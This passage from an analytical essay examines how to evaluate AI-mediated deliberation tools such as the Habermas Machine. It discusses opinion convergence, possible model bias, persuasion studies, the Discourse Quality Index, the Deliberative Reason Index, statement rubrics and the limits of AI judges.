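Opinion change gives the approval ratings less support than it first appears to, because both can rise for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the statement. Someone who is already coming round to the group's view will naturally endorse a statement of it. More agreeable people would both rate the statement higher and move further. A member who has just agreed with a text beginning "we believe..." may also adjust her own position to avoid contradicting herself.

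### Nine questions in a virtual assembly

Most participants came from an online platform for paid studies. Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom they recruited with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies. The group matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status, and met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. The sessions did not include the fact-finding and expert testimony that are normally part of citizens' assemblies.

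Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions, they found some evidence that they did:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
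| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

Asylum and national pride are the most interesting rows, because support rose from under half to over half. People simply joining the majority would not produce that shift unless many had started out neutral. Something in the process seems to have favoured one side, possibly better arguments or the model.

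All five shifts were towards agreeing with the proposal. They don't all favour the same political party, which counts against a simple partisan slant in the model. But a model that tends to write favourably about any proposal it is given could also produce this pattern.

Tessler and colleagues tested for model bias by calculating what fraction of each group's statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They then checked whether groups with a higher fraction moved further towards agreeing, and found no significant relationship (coefficient 0.11, standard error 0.07). In a similar check on the earlier experiments, groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move significantly further towards the majority (coefficient 0.058, standard error 0.07).

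Tessler, Evans and colleagues later summarised the bias analysis as revealing "no statistical relationship", but failing to detect a relationship doesn't show that there isn't one. If we read the coefficient as a relation between two proportions, groups whose statements all leaned towards agreeing moved an estimated 11 percentage points further than groups whose statements never did, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 25. The largest shift in the assembly was 15 points, so the data can't exclude a bias big enough to matter. The measure of a text's position is also imprecise, which tends to make a real relationship look smaller.

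A bigger limitation is that the check relies on differences between groups. If the model tilted nearly all statements towards agreement, the groups would have similar scores, leaving little variation to correlate, even if the tilt had changed everyone's opinion. The check would also miss a statement that matched the group's median position exactly but presented the supporters' arguments more persuasively.

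A language model could plausibly have a fairly uniform tilt. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve people's social media posts on contested subjects, with instructions to preserve each post's meaning. Even among posts that stayed on the same side, the edits shifted the strength of the opinion in a consistent direction. Gemma 3 12B pushed posts in favour of the subject on every topic tested except atheism. Editing one person's post is a different task from combining five opinions, and the Habermas Machine used another model with its own training, so these findings justify looking for a tilt in its statements but don't show that there is one. A researcher could use the public data to check, question by question, whether the statements leaned to one side of the opinions that went into them.

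### Why views might converge

The hopeful explanation is that members revised their views because they read reasons they hadn't considered. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about the issue and about other people's viewpoints. But members might also have conformed to the group view presented in the statement, or good writing might have persuaded them regardless of the argument's merits. Or they might have guessed that the researchers hoped to find common ground, and answered accordingly. The 372 people who read separate opinions answered the same before-and-after questions without converging, which counts against that last explanation, though rating group statements makes the purpose of the study more obvious.

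Convergence alone isn't enough to distinguish between these, and good deliberation doesn't always produce it. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two large online deliberative polls in which a control group filled in the survey twice without deliberating. The controls' opinions drew closer together on 97% of questions in one poll and 98% in the other. Among the 6,342 people who deliberated in the 2022 poll, opinions drew apart on 28 of 71 questions. Judged by convergence, the controls did better than the deliberators that year. In the 2023 poll, the deliberators converged somewhat more than the controls.

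Goyal and colleagues propose looking at who changed places with whom. If everyone drifts towards the middle, the keenest supporter of votes at 16 is still the keenest afterwards, as we would expect from conformity. If people reconsider, a doubter may end up keener than someone who began as a supporter. They measure this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of participants before and after:

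τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

In the 2022 poll, the median τ was 0.296 for the controls and 0.248 for the deliberators, so about 35% and 38% of pairs swapped places. The difference appeared on 97% of questions, but the controls, who did not deliberate, swapped almost as many pairs as the deliberators. Applying this measure to the Habermas Machine would therefore require a comparison with the 372 people who read separate opinions, since a τ of 0.25 means little by itself.

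A third event in the same study gives some support to the learning explanation. When speakers justified their views better, groups moved further towards the side those speakers favoured, and this was true even of members who said nothing on the topic. However, a language model scored justification by looking for examples or anecdotes in what people said, so a vivid story would have scored well even if it proved nothing.

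Li and colleagues' experiment tests more directly whether opinion change goes with good discussion. Before the group chat, some participants spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about their reasoning and offered no opinions, while others watched a video. The groups that had talked to the AI then had better discussions, as measured by a standard index of reasoning and respect. But members' opinions changed by about the same amount from start to finish (0.73 points with the AI's questions and 0.79 with the video). The AI's questions mainly made some of the change happen before the discussion. Groups did converge somewhat more with the AI's questions (0.56 points against 0.37), so convergence may indicate a little about quality that the total amount of change does not. Li and colleagues say they regard a change of belief as neither good nor bad in itself.

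### Follow-ups, quizzes and a misleading statement

Tessler and colleagues measured participants' opinions only on the day of the deliberation. Contacting participants again months later would help to show whether they had really changed their minds, because someone who had reported a new opinion only to please the researchers would have little reason to keep reporting it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems argued for political positions in text conversations, and people's agreement rose by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points of that increase remained. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That seems right for the part that lasted, but forgetting, politeness or both could explain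 the rest.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. If convergence in the Habermas Machine groups faded at a similar rate, about three of the eight points would remain after a month, just enough for the three sets of experiments combined to detect if every participant came back. At the ten-month rate, only about one point would remain, which would be too small to detect.

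A lasting change could still come from persuasive writing. The same 2025 study found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message from it. That advantage was 2.94 points, which implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points. A single message can therefore shift someone's answer, although these messages argued for one side, which group statements usually don't do.

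Knowledge questions would test the learning explanation better than asking people whether they learned anything. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. A short quiz before and after the session could cover relevant facts, such as whether sixteen-year-olds can already vote in other countries. Most Habermas Machine questions involve values as well as facts, so members should also write down the best argument for the opposing view, and people who hold that view should grade it.

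This would partly answer another objection that Sætra makes in CACM. Sætra points out that the researchers never measured whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents, so the machine may have produced wording that did not resolve the underlying tensions. Understanding can also improve without changing anyone's final position. Li and colleagues' participants reported understanding the other side's reasons better after the AI's questions, although their opinions changed no more than other participants' did.

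To separate conformity from persuasion, researchers could give some groups a misleading statement. Suppose the voting-age group, in which three members support lowering the age, reads a fluent text that fairly describes everyone's reasons but wrongly reports that most members want to keep the age at 18. If members move towards 18, they are following the reported majority. Another group could read a text that gets the majority right but supports it with an invented figure about turnout. If that figure moves people as much as a true one would, the text persuades them whether or not it is sound. The researchers would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards.

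Asking members why they moved would also help. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed questions with three AI agents that sometimes all disagreed with them. Participants reported separately on compliance (going along with the others) and conversion (actually coming to agree). The discussions covered both value questions, where people may conform to fit in, and factual ones, where they may treat other people's answers as evidence.

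Nobody seems to have tested a misleading group statement, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that one containing an invented figure would still persuade participants. In their results, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. A group could therefore converge on a false claim and endorse the statement containing it, and the session would count as a success on both opinion change and approval.

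## Measuring the quality of reasoning separately from approval

Only someone who examines the reasoning will notice that a group has endorsed a false claim. For over twenty years, political scientists have had tools for examining reasoning, which they built mainly for parliaments and citizens' assemblies. Some score what people say to each other, and others check whether people's reasons fit their conclusions. More recently, researchers have begun to score the finished text.

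### Coding a discussion

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 so that coders could apply Habermas's standards for discussion. According to *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026), coders work from a transcript and score each speech that makes a proposal about the policy in seven categories: participation, how fully speakers justify their proposals, whether they appeal to the common good, three kinds of respect, and willingness to look for compromise.

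The category closest to good reasoning is the level of justification. Li and colleagues adapted the index for online chats, where a message scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the message contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A position without a reason | "The voting age should be 16." |
| 1 | A reason with no stated link to the position, or only an illustration | "It should be 16. Sixteen-year-olds can pay tax." |
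| 2 | A complete link between reason and position | "Sixteen-year-olds can pay tax, and taxpayers should have a say in how the government spends it." |
| 3 | Two complete justifications | The previous message, plus "Starting at school would also build the habit of voting, because teachers could explain how it works." |

A message also scores from 0 to 3 for its treatment of counterarguments, with 0 for ignoring them and 3 for acknowledging that they have value. No category measures whether a reason is true, so a complete argument from a false premise gets the same score as one from a true premise.

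### Comparing reasons with conclusions

The Deliberative Reason Index, which Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri introduced in 2022, uses surveys instead of a transcript. Before and after deliberating, participants judge a list of considerations and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers compare how closely the two agree on the considerations with how closely they agree on the options. Flechtner calls the match between these "intersubjective consistency". The more closely two people agree on the considerations, the more they should tend to agree on the options.

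Suppose Priya and Tom are discussing the voting age. They rank four considerations by importance, and these rankings are the same before and after the session:

| Consideration | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-year-olds live with the results of elections | 1 | 2 |
| People who vote young keep voting | 2 | 4 |
| Schools teach civics badly | 3 | 1 |
| Sixteen-year-olds are easily influenced | 4 | 3 |

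Their rankings of the options do change:

| Option | Priya before | Tom before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the age to 16 now | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lower it once schools teach civics better | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep it at 18 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between the two people's ranks for an item and *n* is the number of items. For the considerations, the squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 0 and the two people's reasons are unrelated. For the options, it rises from −0.5 to 1. The gap between agreement on reasons and agreement on conclusions is therefore

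before: | 0 − (−0.5) | = 0.5

after: | 0 − 1 | = 1

The full index averages these gaps over every pair in the group and rescales the result so that smaller gaps score higher. Priya and Tom's opinions have converged, and both would now endorse a statement calling for better civics teaching first, but their score on the index has fallen.

Two people who rank both the considerations and the options in opposite orders have a correlation of −1 on each, so there is no gap between their two correlations. They get the best possible score without agreeing on anything. This is intentional, because the index measures whether people's disagreements make sense in light of their reasons.

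Priya and Tom may have done nothing wrong. Cass Sunstein defended agreements in which people support the same decision for different reasons, and this index would penalise many such agreements. The index also gives a high score to a group whose members share a false belief and draw the same conclusion from it. Flechtner adds that researchers have no standard way of constructing the survey, which makes it risky to compare results between studies. If the survey left out a consideration that Priya and Tom shared, their agreement would look less reasoned than it was.

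### Scoring the finished text

A rubric can be applied to a group statement with no transcript or survey. The one that Ravi and colleagues used in Agora draws partly on the Discourse Quality Index. It combines specificity (*S*, from 0 to 3), justification (*J*, from 0 to 2) and acknowledgment of other views (*P*, 0 or 1):

Q = V · (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

*V* is 0 for an irrelevant or bad-faith entry and 1 for anything else.

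Suppose a statement proposes a voting age of 16, gives an incomplete argument for it and mentions that some people have doubts. It scores 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 0.72. A second statement sets out several linked conditions and argues for them fully, but doesn't mention the opposing view. It scores 3, 2 and 0, for a total of 0.67, which is lower than the first statement's total even though its argument is stronger.

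Ravi and colleagues weighted the three parts equally because they had no strong theoretical reason to do otherwise, but the weighting strongly affected their result. Students who heard the panel members' reasons outscored the others by 0.11, and about 0.09 of that came from acknowledging other views. "Higher quality" in this experiment therefore mostly means that the statements mentioned other people's opinions. An AI mediator that has just received everyone's opinions should do well on such a rubric almost automatically.

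### Which measures fit which systems

| System | Discourse Quality Index (needs people replying to each other) | Deliberative Reason Index (needs surveys before and after) | Statement rubric (needs a finished text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Poor fit: people write opinions and critiques but never reply to one another | Possible with an added survey, since the experiments recorded positions but not rankings of considerations | Good fit |
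| Collective Constitutional AI | Poor fit: people vote on short proposals | Possible with an added survey | Partial fit: a principle can be specific, but usually comes without reasons |
| Moral graph elicitation | Poor fit: each person talks only to a chatbot | Possible with an added survey | Partial fit: a values card describes what one person pays attention to and doesn't argue for a policy |

Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention the ideas behind both indices when they explain what deliberative quality involves, although the Habermas Machine neither assesses the substance of opinions nor checks facts. The designers deliberately kept participants apart, partly so that people would feel free to say what they really thought. The drawback is that there is no exchange between participants to code.

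Coders could still score the opinions for justification and treat each critique as a reply to the group statement, though a critique responds to the model's version of what the others said. A high rubric score for the statement itself might reflect the model's reasoning rather than the participants', because the model wrote it. Five people could submit positions without giving any reasons and receive a well-argued paragraph in return.

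### An AI that asks questions first

The Discourse Quality Index fits better when AI helps people prepare to talk with each other, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with AI questions before a group chat. Each of the 1,173 participants first read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

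Some participants then spent seven minutes with the AI, which had instructions to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and neither praise nor criticise the person's position. It asked, for example, how the policy would work in practice or how an opponent might see it. Others wrote about much the same questions on their own, and the rest watched the unrelated video. Each ten-minute chat had three people from the same condition, and there were 391 groups, about 130 per condition.

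A language model scored the chats on the adapted index. The table shows the differences in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*):

| Comparison | All groups | 303 groups with opposing views | 88 groups without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions vs video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| AI questions vs writing alone | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Writing alone vs video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

A difference of 0.31 means that about 62% of the groups prepared by the AI scored above the median video group. To illustrate the effect, Li and colleagues quote two pairs of participants whose scores differ by 1.7 and 3.6 points. The average difference between the AI and video groups was 0.23 points, so these examples suggest a larger change than most groups experienced.

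The gain appeared in the groups whose members disagreed. A gain of the same size can't be ruled out in the other groups, because there were only 88 of them and the margin of error is wide enough to include it. The advantage over writing alone is less certain than the advantage over the video, because it just misses statistical significance in an analysis of individual participants (p = 0.067).

It is also unclear which aspects of the discussions improved. Compared with the video groups, the AI groups scored higher on justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts at consensus, but none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The only significant difference in any single category was in justification, where the AI groups scored higher than the groups that had written alone (*d* = 0.27), but Li and colleagues did not correct that result for the number of categories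 they tested.

The AI's questions seem to have helped participants across the range of scores, whereas writing alone mainly raised the scores of those near the top. This would matter to an organiser who wants less confident speakers to contribute too.

### What the participants noticed

Li and colleagues also asked participants about themselves before and after the chat. Before the chat, people who had talked to the AI reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better than people in either other condition did (*d* of about 0.16). They also reported more empathy for opponents than people who had written alone did.

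After the chat, none of these self-reports differed significantly between the AI and video conditions, including how well people understood the policy, how prepared they felt and how far they empathised with opponents. The AI groups had measurably better discussions, but participants' answers did not clearly show it. The study may have missed a small effect on empathy (*d* = 0.14, p = 0.059).

The groups that wrote alone show the reverse pattern. Writing lowered people's ratings of their own understanding of the policy (*d* = −0.20 compared with the video), and the drop lasted through the chat, yet their discussions scored no worse. This seems to be because writing made people notice what they didn't know. About 42% of the writers admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of those who talked to the AI. People who admitted a gap rated their understanding at about 4.2 out of 7, and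 the others at about 5. The lower rating may well be more accurate, but an organiser who relied on it would conclude that the exercise had left people worse informed.

Self-reports and coded quality can also agree. In Agora, students who had heard the panel members' reasons rated their understanding of other people's views higher (5.60 against 4.72), and their statements acknowledged other views more often. Both measures concerned the same narrow skill, which the tool was designed to teach. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of their problem-solving, interest, feedback from the tool or weighing of alternatives, or in the specificity or justification of their statements.

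These comparisons are all between group averages. They show that a change in one measure doesn't guarantee a change in the other, but they don't show whether the people in the best discussions were also the most satisfied.

### Satisfaction and coded quality together

The most direct evidence would come from a study that measured participants' satisfaction, had independent coders score the quality of reasoning in the same deliberations, and reported the correlation. Very few such studies seem to exist, and apparently none cover the Habermas Machine, Collective Constitutional AI or moral graph elicitation.

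*Agreement and Disagreement in Group Deliberation* (Stromer-Galley and Muhlberger, 2008) examined how the agreement and disagreement people expressed in online discussions without AI affected their satisfaction. This links satisfaction to what people said, but agreement is a poor measure of reasoning quality, since people can agree with a bad argument and object to a good one.

*A Framework for Assessing the Quality of Democratic Deliberation* assessed both satisfaction and reasoning in sessions where older members of the public discussed who should consent to dementia research on a patient's behalf. Participants were very satisfied, and they used new information, treated each other with respect and reasoned their way to recommendations. Both results are encouraging, but because nearly everything went well, they provide little evidence about whether satisfaction would have fallen if the reasoning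 had been worse.

Of the AI studies, Alsobay and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring the quality of reasoning separately from approval. Most groups chose the wrong city but still rated themselves as successful.

These results are a reason for caution about the favourable self-reports from other projects. Habermas Machine participants rarely felt unwanted pressure, and users of Stanford's platform rated automated moderation as highly as human moderation, including on whether the discussion covered opposing arguments. Participants know best whether they felt pressured, but they can be less reliable on whether opposing arguments came up, because someone who has never heard the best argument against her view won't notice that it was missing. Whether those arguments came up is partly a factual question, which researchers could answer from a transcript.

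The order in which people read comments can also affect how fair a process feels. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues in which participants felt better represented, and thought the procedure fairer, when the comments began with views like their own and moved gradually towards different ones. This may be a sensible way to introduce people to disagreement, but it raises ratings of fairness without anyone having reasoned better.

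Researchers could use existing data to calculate the correlation between approval and quality. Li and colleagues have a quality score for every group, and they asked participants whether they felt heard and respected, were able to express their views and learned something new. For the Habermas Machine, coders could score the published statements with a rubric and compare those scores with group members' ratings of agreement and quality.

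The comparison should use statements written for the same group on the same question, because differences between topics could otherwise create a false correlation or hide a real one. In Agora, for example, the students with access to the reasons averaged 50 out of 100 for their statements on the minimum wage but 43 on hiring foreign workers. Detecting a weak correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 independent statements. The Habermas Machine experiments produced thousands, though statements for the same group aren't fully independent. If members' quality ratings barely correlated with the rubric scores, it would be hard to argue that those ratings measure reasoning, at least as the rubric defines it.

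### Weaknesses of the alternatives

Independent measures of reasoning quality also involve contested choices. Shizgal and colleagues point out that the Discourse Quality Index has no standard way to combine its categories into one score. Li and colleagues added the raw scores, which gives more weight to categories with longer scales. Shizgal and colleagues put every category on the same four-point scale and averaged the scores. The two teams could therefore rank the same discussions differently.

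The original index also leaves out clarifying questions, although "What happens to sixteen-year-olds who have left school?" might be the most useful thing anyone says about the voting age. *Improving the Operationalization and Measurement of Deliberative Quality by Analyzing Interactions* (Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues) objects more broadly that existing measures score each contribution separately, while theorists treat quality as a property of a whole exchange. Five speakers could do well in most categories by giving polished speeches without ever engaging with each other.

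A more political criticism is that these measures favour people who already know how to argue formally. According to Flechtner, Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation should make room for storytelling and rhetoric so that people with different backgrounds can take part. Suppose a sixteen-year-old who cares for a disabled parent describes the week when the council cut their support. On the justification scale in the table above, her story counts as an illustration and scores at most 1, even if it explains better than any other message why the decision concerns her.

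In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for emotion and storytelling as well as rationality and civility in 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. Public figures were mostly civil and rational. Other users engaged more with one another, showed more humour and negative emotion, and were more often uncivil. A measure limited to civility and rationality would rank the public figures higher and miss some of what the others did well. Frey and colleagues found that models can detect the less formal qualities, though these are harder to recognise because they depend on context.

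An AI mediator could make this bias harder to see. If it turned the young carer's story into a tidy reason about "those affected by public services", the statement would score higher for justification but lose most of what she had contributed.

### Coders and AI judges

Human coders disagree with one another. Li and colleagues had three online raters score each of 108 messages. On the simplest judgment in the scheme, whether a message was relevant to the policy, all three agreed 84% of the time.

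The AI judge's scores correlated fairly well with the combined human scores for the total (0.70) and for justification (0.74). The correlation was 0.49 for respect towards counterarguments and only 0.05 for respect towards groups. In that last category, the AI and the human raters gave the same score to 73% of messages, but the AI's scores barely predicted which messages people found more respectful.

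The judge was also the same model, Gemma 4, that had talked to participants before their discussions. If participants picked up phrasing that Gemma favours, the judge might have scored their messages higher for using it. Li and colleagues rescored the messages with another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two sets of group scores correlated at 0.88. This is reassuring, but Google developed both models, so they may share some preferences.

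Shizgal and colleagues rely more heavily on agreement between models. They had a language model write new coding schemes for 100 transcripts of Israeli parliamentary committees, and then had several models from different developers apply them. The models agreed more when the scheme came from the transcripts than when it came from academic theory. They recognise that agreement doesn't establish validity, so they also compared the scores with a separate AI's human-validated judgments of short exchanges. Scores from every scheme correlated with these judgments at above 0.58. But the models would also agree with each other if they all scored polished speech too highly.

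This risk is greatest when an AI judges text by another AI. Zaghouani cites CounselBench, a study based on 2,000 expert evaluations, in which AI judges consistently overrated models' answers. An AI judge comparing the Habermas Machine's statements with those of human mediators might rate the machine's higher for their fluency, as participants may have done. The supposedly independent measure would then repeat the bias it was meant to detect.

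Developers can test whether the judge rewards fluency by giving it the same argument in smooth and in clumsy prose. If the scores differ while human readers understand both versions equally well, the judge is partly scoring fluency. Developers could also test whether the judge detects an invalid inference in a well-written statement.

### Benchmarks and a right to object

Enríquez and colleagues argue that user satisfaction can conflict with deliberative quality, because users may prefer validation to challenge and simplicity to nuance. They call on AI researchers to develop shared benchmarks for deliberative quality, using both indices and measures such as knowledge gained. Researchers could then compare systems that currently each report a different kind of approval.

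Some of the suggested measures, such as consensus formation and scores for agreement across political divides, could reintroduce approval as a measure of success, because a system could do well on them with a bland statement. A benchmark that reports agreement and quality of reasoning separately would at least let readers see when a system had raised one at the expense of the other.

A benchmark also needs a definition of a good score. Bächtiger and Lindell note in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* that research has not produced thresholds for high and low deliberative quality. They use a best-practice case for comparison instead. Developers could do the same by having one set of coders score an AI-mediated process and a well-run citizens' assembly on the same question.

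Zaghouani instead argues that participants should be able to trace how a system represented them and challenge it when it gets them wrong, whatever the average rating. The proposed system would divide a group statement into clauses and link each clause to the contributions it most resembles. It would then remove a contribution and generate the statement again. If the clause about civics teaching disappears without Tom's opinion, his opinion probably caused it. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so the system would have to repeat this several times before it could tell Tom with confidence whether his opinion affected the statement.

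Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Each person would get three challenges per round, or more if their group is underrepresented. Someone whose group made up a tenth of participants would get nearly five. A lone dissenter would have more influence this way than by giving a low rating, which is averaged with everyone else's. The number of successful challenges would also be a useful measure of how accurately the system represents people.

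Tracing shows where a clause came from but not whether it is sound. If one member of the voting-age group invents a turnout figure and the model repeats it, the system could correctly trace the clause to that member, who would have no reason to challenge it. The other four would still need a way to find out that the figure was false.
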